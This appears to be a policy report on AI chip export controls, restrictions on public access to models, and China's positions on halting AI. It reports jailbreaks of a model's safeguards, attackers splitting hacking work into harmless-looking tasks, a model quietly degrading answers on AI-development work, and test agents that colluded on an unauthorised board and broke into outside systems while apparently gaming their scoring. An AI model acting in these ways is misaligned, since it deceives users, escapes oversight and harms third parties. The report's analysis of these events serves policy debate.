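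High prices also suggest that China is short of chips. Smuggled chips can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, Epoch AI reports. Before the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers had spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, when a new H100 cost about $34,000. The H20's fast memory made it worth more than its computing power suggests, but buyers free to choose other chips would be unlikely to have paid so much. Chinese officials would presumably like DeepSeek to run on Huawei chips, but it was still producing most of its output on Western hardware when SemiAnalysis examined it.

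### How far Chinese models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Trump has claimed that America leads by a year or more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has the latest measurement, from October. It describes GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

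Epoch AI's general measure covers much more than cyber skills, so the October figure doesn't show that China has fallen further behind since May. A developer can be close to the frontier in mathematics or writing but well behind in finding software flaws. On cyber tasks alone, the July and October figures overlap.

Open models and Chinese models are also different categories, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some open models are American. When the best open model is Chinese, China's lag on that test is the same as the open models' lag, or shorter if China has a better closed model.

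A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the best models gain 15 points a year on some test, a model 5 points behind is 4 months behind. If they gained only 10 points a year, the same gap would be 6 months.

Users' votes make the gap look smaller still. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). Arena uses a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))). The 2.7% gap that commentators often quote, which is 39 divided by 1,464, means little because the scale has no natural zero. Votes also mostly reflect everyday questions, on which a person may not notice the better model.

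All these figures compare released models. American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for months, so the lag behind their unreleased models may be longer. That could bring Trump's figure closer to the truth, but the measurements of released models do not support it.

### What a short lag can show

The six-month lag alone cannot show whether the controls have worked. Critics cite how short it is as evidence of failure, but no one knows how good China's models would be if its companies had been able to buy any chips they wanted. The controls have had a considerable effect if China would otherwise have drawn level or taken the lead, but none that these tests can detect if it would have been six months behind anyway.

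No one has yet tested how China would do if it were truly cut off from American chips. Its developers bought H20s legally, rented newer chips abroad and used smuggled ones. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. If so, these models are some evidence of how well Washington enforced the controls, but very little evidence of whether China could do without the chips.

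Following also takes fewer resources than leading. A company that is behind knows which methods have worked and can skip many of the failed experiments. It can read published research, start from open models and train on answers it has collected from a rival's model. These advantages can keep the lag short even when the follower has far fewer chips, though they don't help it much in overtaking the leader.

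A shortage of chips will probably limit how many people China's models can serve before it limits how good the best one is. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. If one frontier training run occupies 100,000 of them, China could supply it with 5% of its stock, provided the chips were in the right places, and its best model might be nearly as good as America's. But every additional user needs more computing power. If the United States has seven times as many chips as China and both run equally efficient models, the United States can serve about seven times as many people, or serve the same number with seven times as much computation each.

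Revenue figures are consistent with this. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Part of the gap must come from lower prices in China and from models that users can download free, so the gap doesn't measure how many customers the firms turned away for lack of chips.

If training runs grew faster than China's stock of chips, the controls would begin to limit the quality of China's best models as well as the number of people who can use them. A run that used 500,000 H100-equivalents would take up a quarter of what China had at the end of 2025, and no single Chinese company owns close to that many. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000.

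## The case for restricting citizens' access instead of research

A shortage of chips already limits how many people Chinese models can serve. Another proposal would make restricting users the main policy. States would continue their civil and military research and restrict only what the public may do with the results. An ordinary user might get a model that drafts letters and writes software but refuses to help break into a network. The armed forces, the intelligence services and some approved companies would keep the full version.

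### Why states might accept it

Restricting citizens' access to AI would not require any government to give up a military or scientific programme. It also would not create the fear that a rival will continue research alone, because both states would continue.

Restricting access would also require much less trust between governments than halting research. If the United States keeps hacking tools away from anonymous Americans, it protects other Americans whatever China does, so neither country would need inspectors in the other's laboratories.

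That argument depends on where the harm falls. Suppose that letting the public use a dangerous function does 5 units of damage at home and 3 in the other state, and that a state loses 4 units of benefit by withholding it. Each state will withhold it without an agreement, because it gives up 4 to avoid 5. If the damage is instead 3 at home and 5 abroad, neither state will withhold it alone, although each loses 8 if neither does and only 4 if both do. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Cybercrime may be closer to the second case, since Russian ransomware gangs mostly attack foreign companies and leave Russian ones alone.

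Supporters can also point out that the US government already restricts access to AI by nationality and by use. Whether a company needs a chip license depends partly on where its parent is based, and the remote-access rule treats a Chinese company that recommends videos differently from one that runs a chatbot. Limits on who may use a finished model would extend the same principle from chips to models.

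### Restrictions by governments

China has the most developed system for restricting citizens' access to AI. Its network filters block ChatGPT and many other foreign services. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register the service. Under a February 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer, many of them political. China's internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

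These rules exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory in Beijing therefore needs this approval only to release a model to the public, not to train one. That is very close to the proposal, although the Chinese government's main purpose was to control information.

Russia considered banning foreign services and then backed away. In March 2026 its Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law that would have let the state ban or restrict "cross-border" AI services. A lawyer quoted in Газета.Ru's *Почему ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini хотят заблокировать, когда это произойдет* thought this might apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Services with more than 500,000 daily users would have had to store data about Russian users in Russia for three years.

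But OpenAI and Anthropic already shut Russians out, as pointed out in *В россии готовят запрет на ChatGPT и Gemini* (2026), from the Ukrainian financial site Минфин. The draft would mainly have hurt Russian resellers, Telegram bots and companies that had built Western models into their own products. In June, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government was not considering any bans on foreign AI, according to Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026).

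The law that Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026 covers models with at least a billion parameters and favours two kinds, "sovereign" and "national". A Russian company must control a sovereign model at every stage and be able to reproduce its whole development, including training. A national model may use foreign components with an open licence, so a Russian company could presumably start from a Chinese open-weight model. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the conditions both kinds must meet. The Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship must hold more than half the votes in the developer, the model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and it must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

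From 1 March 2027, the Russian government can name sectors that may use only sovereign or national models. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in October that this would apply to critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields, and that other companies would choose for themselves, according to Life.ru's *Мишустин*. A foreign model already in use in such a sector on that date can stay until 1 September 2032 if its data remain in Russia. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that the authorities have not yet set penalties.

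A draft decree described in Ведомости's *Планка вместо списка* (2026) would go further. Public administration, tax offices, hospitals, schools and critical infrastructure would have to choose a sovereign model over a national one unless the sovereign model cost more than 1.5 times as much.

Russia's rules restrict institutions but leave private citizens free to use whatever AI they can access. The rules are also meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Interfax's *Мишустин заявил, что РФ продолжает оставаться в гонке больших ИИ-моделей* reports that Mishustin justified this aim by saying that leading countries limit the transfer of key technologies. A Russian model that was good at hacking could meet the definition of a sovereign model as easily as a harmless one could.

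American politicians have mostly tried to keep Chinese models out. Texas and several other states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress that June, would stop federal agencies from using models made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed banning imports of Chinese AI, which critics said could make it a crime to download a DeepSeek model. The sponsors mainly worried about spying and dependence on China, so these bills too have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

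The 2023 chip rule required a license to export a consumer graphics card to China if its TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, was over the limit. People can run small models on such a card at home, but companies can also install many of them in servers. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090D, which was about a tenth slower and just under the limit. Chinese gamers therefore lost very little, and the rule did almost nothing to stop individuals from using AI.

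Customer checks by cloud companies come closer to restricting access. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing that rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires customer checks, but an individual who pays for a chatbot falls far below its threshold.

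### Restrictions by companies

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia. OpenAI tightened its exclusion in July 2024 by blocking connections to its programming interface (API) from China and other unsupported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by owners in unsupported countries. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access. Such a subsidiary would similarly need a license to buy chips.

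People get around these exclusions through resellers and with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Life.ru's *Путин призвал развивать ИИ в интересах России без избыточных запретов* (2026) shows how ordinary this is. The article reports Putin's view that blocking technology is impossible, and according to the caption, the editors made its illustration with ChatGPT. The site receives money from the Ministry of Digital Development, which proposed the restrictions in March.

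Competitors evade the exclusions on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer.

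Companies also restrict what their models can be used for. They use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous answers.

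Some companies then give vetted users capabilities that the classifiers block for other users. Since April 2026, Anthropic has reserved its Mythos models for partners in Project Glasswing, who use them to find and fix flaws in important software. In September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the top level on its scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

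Vetting can also protect a company's business. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, openly passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. But when it detected work on developing advanced AI, it gave a worse answer without telling the user. aicentral's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document and that developers noticed within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, but it kept the restriction. Anthropic's staff can use its models to build better AI, so the restriction hinders competitors' research but not Anthropic's.

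### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

The US government's actions led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, though the government did not order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter that forbade access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

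The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese model.

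Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Even then, the standard would not have restricted training.

The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards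 for future models.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement at the government's request, without an order. It first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, but said it did not think this should become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

By mid-2026 the US government was already doing part of what the proposal recommends, though under a law meant for exports. It is doubtful whether that law lets the government decide who may use a model. If it does, developers will have to consider checking their users' nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises.

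The order also affected researchers as well as users. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models their own company had built, and American AI laboratories employ many foreigners. A restriction by nationality can therefore slow research, including safety research, even if nobody intends it to.

### How access restrictions differ from chip controls

| | Chip controls | Access restrictions |
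|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Buying chips, and renting them in large numbers | Using a finished model or some of its functions |
| Who enforces it | The US government, chip sellers and allied governments | Each government at home, and the companies that run the models |
| How it leaks | Smuggling, front companies and renting from unconnected operators | VPNs, resellers, jailbreaks and open-weight models |
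| Who bears the cost | Chip sellers, and developers in the target country | Users, and developers that lose customers |

Access restrictions work much faster than chip controls, which take years to have their full effect. Anthropic had shut off both models by 9:59 on the evening of the order, less than five hours after the letter arrived. But a government can reverse an access restriction almost as quickly, and this one lasted less than three weeks. Even after a chip control is lifted, a rival that missed a year's supply of chips cannot get the lost computing time back.

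Leaks also have different consequences. Smuggling 1,000 chips into China adds only that many to its stock, and the next 1,000 will be just as hard to bring in. Someone who copies a model's weights can make any number of further copies for almost nothing. A jailbreak is in between, since it can spread to thousands of users in a day but stops working once the company fixes the flaw.

Chip controls mainly hurt companies in the target country and their suppliers, whereas the order of June 2026 cut off Americans along with everyone else. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Restrictions by nationality may encourage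 friendly countries to build their own AI, and any future halt would then need the agreement of more countries.

The two measures also differ in purpose, since chip controls are meant to hold back a rival state and access restrictions are meant to keep dangerous tools from people who might misuse them. Washington combined the two purposes in June when it used nationality to judge who was dangerous. This was a crude test because it would have allowed an American criminal access while denying it to a British hospital.

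### Misuse by the public

Access restrictions are most useful against misuse by the public, and there is now some evidence of such misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

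The second case also shows how hard it is to exclude anyone. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the hackers got accounts anyway, told the model they worked for a security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed only because it could monitor its own service. It then closed the accounts and warned the victims, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running a downloaded model.

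There is less evidence that AI helps amateurs make biological weapons. In a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, about 150 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks relevant to making a virus. Those who could use AI were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than those who had only the internet. But the models of late 2026 are considerably better, and the trial cannot show whether they would help amateurs.

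A restriction reduces misuse only if the model offers something that people can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed that companies judge a jailbreak partly by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. A narrow jailbreak would score low if it let users find only flaws that any free model can find. Judged by what each model adds to existing tools, the case for keeping Mythos 5 from the general public was much stronger than the case for withholding Fable 5, which was weak if Anthropic's tests are sound.

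### Accidents inside laboratories

Limiting public access to AI does not prevent accidents during a company's own tests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

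The American testing organisation METR investigated the breach and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. No customer or foreign government took part, so even a perfectly enforced ban on public use would not have prevented the breach.

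Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for trusted partners, published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. Vetting had kept criminals away from Mythos 5, but it did not protect the public from Anthropic's own mistake.

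This is a serious weakness if one's main fear is losing control of a superintelligence. Such a system might cause a disaster before its developer released it to customers, and restricting the public's access would not prevent that. The proposal might even increase the danger. Outsiders often find faults that a developer has missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and fewer people would be looking for them if the best models stayed inside the companies that built them.

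Restrictions could instead reduce the risk by slowing development. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for part of their research with money from customers, and a company that could not sell its best model would have less to spend on the next one. But governments could replace the lost income, and a government that wanted to lead in AI probably would. Development would then continue with more government funding, and the public would scrutinize it less.

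### Use by armies

The proposal deliberately exempts military use, because governments would not accept it otherwise. It therefore cannot reduce the fear that a rival's AI might cancel out a country's nuclear deterrent. The earlier case for refusing a halt assumes that states fear each other more than they fear criminals. If that is true, the proposal is easy to agree on partly because it avoids the main dispute.

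Companies have sometimes tried to restrict the state's use of AI as well. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, moved in March to punish the company by designating it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to limit everyone else's use of its AI. The Chinese and Russian governments would be even less likely to let a company refuse them.

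### The problem of open weights

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a little more training, and they can run the model themselves if a service blocks them. In March 2026, Minfin reported that Russian businesses and state bodies were being encouraged to replace foreign services with the Chinese open models Qwen and DeepSeek, run on their own servers.

Open weights weaken the proposal's best argument, which is that a government can enforce limits at home without trusting others. This is true only while dangerous models stay on computers run by companies in its own country. Once a developer anywhere publishes an equally capable model, the government must either accept that its citizens will have it or try to police downloads. A person can carry a model on a portable drive, so policing would mean inspecting private computers. A better remedy would be an agreement among states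 not to publish models above a certain level of danger. That would be far less demanding than a halt, but Washington and Beijing would still have to depend on each other to comply.

Until then, a restriction mostly gains time. If open models' lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks also held for Mythos, which Anthropic began sharing with partners in April, open models would have reached a similar level in October or November. Software companies can fix many flaws in half a year if they know about them, and Project Glasswing is meant to let them do so before attackers have comparable tools.

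The benefit of restricting access depends on what defenders do with the extra time. Banks and large software companies can patch their systems within days. Hospitals and small towns often run old systems for years, and they would still be exposed when the open models arrived. There is even less hope of defending against biological threats, because the human body can't be updated like software.

### What users lose

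Most people who ask a model about software flaws or viruses have good reasons. Fable 5's classifiers blocked harmless requests from programmers even before the June order, and the new classifier blocked more. The first version of its biology filter was also very broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, and that it later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. This defence is reasonable, since a biologist who cannot ask about a virus can still use the model for statistics. But the biologist cannot know how long the restriction will last or whom to persuade to lift it.

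Restrictions on cyber functions may also hurt defenders more than attackers. A small company needs the same function to check its own code as an attacker needs to break in. The attacker can get around a refusal with stolen accounts or a jailbreak, while the company will probably accept it. Vetting solves this for well-known organisations, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used free program may not have the documents or contacts to qualify.

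### Privacy and power

If the law makes access depend on nationality, every user has to prove theirs by sending identity documents to an AI company. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Many people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics. In China, where people must register online accounts under their real names, the state could easily use checks for dangerous requests to find critics as well.

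One reply is that societies already accept such checks for explosives and certain medicines. The comparison works well for a function that writes attack code, because few people need it and a license would inconvenience only them, but not for a whole model that people use to write letters and do homework. Restricting functions is therefore easier to defend than restricting entire models, and much easier than excluding whole nationalities.

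The larger objection is that the proposal concentrates power. If officials, soldiers and a few companies have AI that nobody else may use, they gain an advantage over other citizens as well as foreign enemies. A government could use this advantage to watch opponents or to decide which businesses succeed. The administration approved the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol, and those companies had a more capable model than their competitors during the preview. This is a problem even if nobody acted corruptly, because a company that hopes for approval has a good reason not to criticise the people who grant it.

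A halt would have less of this effect, because nobody would be allowed to build the stronger model. But releasing everything is also dangerous, and a single successful attack on a power grid could lead to much harsher limits on freedom than requiring a license for hacking tools.

Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to give reasons, let companies and excluded users appeal, and make each restriction expire unless the government renewed it. Those safeguards would offer substantial protection in the United States, where Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, but much less in Russia or China, where courts rarely rule against the government in security cases.

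## What China has said and done about limits on AI

China's leaders often say that people must keep AI under control, and the state already decides which chatbots its citizens may use, but neither means that China would stop developing AI. No Chinese leader seems to have publicly offered a halt or ruled one out, so outsiders have to infer what Beijing would do from its speeches, laws and spending, the documents it has signed, and what its scientific advisers say.

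### Speeches

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said governments must keep improving their measures against loss of control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty for a halt, opens its brief *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) with these remarks. MIRI favours a halt and chose quotations that suggest China might cooperate. The brief quotes Xi accurately but leaves out that he called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and wanted it to gallop like a horse "with both speed and stability". Right after asking for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the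 national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials commonly use about American technology controls.

Other documents in the brief are also mixed. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. MIRI traces China's willingness to cooperate to its national AI plan of 2017, but that plan's main goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

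In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework "as soon as possible" and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. He also complained that chips were in short supply. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, China called for both common safety rules and faster construction of data centres.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, used the wording closest to a call for a halt. He told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", MIRI reports. But he was talking about regulating AI systems and keeping them under control, and a developer can build in an off switch without stopping research.

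Official statements are better evidence of what a government fears, especially when officials address each other, than of what it will give up, because they don't commit it to anything. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in a Chinese state magazine on six main risks from AI. One, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), was a threat to the country's political regime. *China refuză să încetinească dezvoltarea IA și atacă liderii tech americani* (Știrile ProTV) reports that Chen also called AI new ground for strategic rivalry while recommending wide international cooperation.

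Chen's essay suggests that the security services take the dangers of AI seriously, but this may not lead them to support a halt. If the party fears subversion, it can keep censoring its models, and it may want more capable AI to watch its critics.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

The best test so far came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about their appeal and about Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

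Several news organisations reported this as a refusal to slow down, but the Chinese text of his answer, reprinted in Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), does not mention the pace of development. The reporter had asked about two things, and Guo may have been replying only to the claim that China was a threat.

A Bloomberg reporter asked Guo the next day to elaborate. He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly countries must strengthen safeguards against losing control of it. He added that no single country or company could find an effective solution alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Again he did not say whether China would slow down. Beijing would probably have welcomed the idea on one of these two occasions if it liked it, and could have said no if it wanted to block it. It probably does not want to slow down on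 Amodei's terms but sees no advantage in being the one to refuse.

An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times was much blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026). Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts went further and said Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI were trying to contain China. Global Times is often more combative than the diplomats, so its editorials are an unreliable guide to policy.

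But the same newspaper published Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in which an expert warned that no "winner" of the race could escape the risks of AI. The case for a joint halt depends on both governments believing this.

Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slower pace, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. This is weak evidence of their private views, because business leaders in China seldom challenge national policy in public.

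Later in September, China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions no limit on development. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Guo called the talks an "important pathway" and said they belonged to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen in November that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" in China.

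### Signatures and votes

A signature is worth more than a speech because other governments can hold a country to it, at least in public. China's record since 2023 is mixed:

| Text | What China did | What the text limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Nothing |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Nothing, but it requested a report |
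| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Attended without signing | Nothing |
| "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, September 2024 | Attended without endorsing | Nothing binding |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | One military use, without inspections |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | Signed | Nothing |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026 | Signed | Nothing |

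In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to work together on the risks but did not commit to stopping any AI development.

The 2024 statement is more specific. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022. Xi conceded little, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to AI anyway, and neither side can check that the other is keeping its word. Still, he agreed with a rival to limit what AI does, which a much broader agreement would also require.

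China's position on autonomous weapons shows how it can support a ban while giving up very little. In 2018 it said it would support a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It then defined such weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so the ban would affect almost nothing in development. The 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4, asked only for a report on governments' views, but China still abstained.

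Most of the texts that China has accepted are non-binding. The World AI Cooperation Organisation is a partial exception because its founding agreement is a treaty, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 countries from Africa and 12 from Asia.

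*29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) describes the organisation's purpose as encouraging cooperation and the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. China has accepted a binding agreement that gives it the headquarters of an international organisation, but none that restricts its own AI. Hardly any of the other members could train a frontier model, so they have little frontier development to halt.

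This evidence that China would reject a halt is weaker than it may seem, because no government has yet asked China to sign a treaty limiting AI development.

### Law and enforcement

China's laws restrict the AI services that companies offer the public but do not limit the size of the models they train. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added promises to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to improve the monitoring of risks. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it.

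The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities published on 14 September 2026, comes closer to the concerns behind a halt. According to Mint, it recommends monitoring whether AI's progress could exceed what people expect and can control. The framework does not require laboratories to stop if that happens, but officials could later use its wording in rules.

If Beijing decided on a halt, it could probably impose one on its own companies faster than Washington could. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining, a profitable business that, like AI, fills buildings with specialised chips. The University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April of that year to zero in July. By January 2022 it was back above 20%, because many miners had carried on in secret. The ban shows that the Communist Party will close down a computing industry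 it dislikes, but that it can't always tell whether people obey. The large clusters that train frontier models would be harder to hide than small mines.

### Plans and spending

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for "AI Plus", its programme to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public services. The targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that China's AI industries were worth over a trillion yuan in 2025 and that forecasters expected growth of more than 30% in 2026. A trillion yuan is less than 1% of the Chinese economy, so the government has more to lose in the growth it expects from AI than in what AI earns today.

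China is just as determined to make its own chips. A state fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest in the chip industry, and in October 2025 the party leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Beijing has even held back imports of Nvidia's H200 so that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei, although this leaves them with far less computing power.

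This spending doesn't show that China would refuse a halt, because even a government willing to accept one would spend the money if it expected its rival to continue. But it does show which kinds of halt would most disrupt China's plans. AI Plus mostly spreads the use of existing models, so a limit on the next generation would leave much of the programme intact. A ban on improving chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would block a central aim of Chinese industrial policy.

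Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing told the Global Times that America's advantages are in advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China's are in its large market, industry and range of applications (*What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). If he is right, a limit on the most advanced models would restrict America where it is strongest and leave China free to work on applications.

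### Scientists

Some of China's best-known AI scientists say publicly that they fear AI could cause a catastrophe. Since October 2023 they have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of conferences that end with joint statements. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. Xue Lan, who chairs a government committee of experts on AI governance, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also signed.

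At the first meeting, in England, the participants recommended "red lines" that would require developers to shut down a system and all its copies if it crossed them. In Beijing in March 2024 they named five. An AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power
- help people make weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
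- deceive its makers about its abilities or about whether it might cross the other lines

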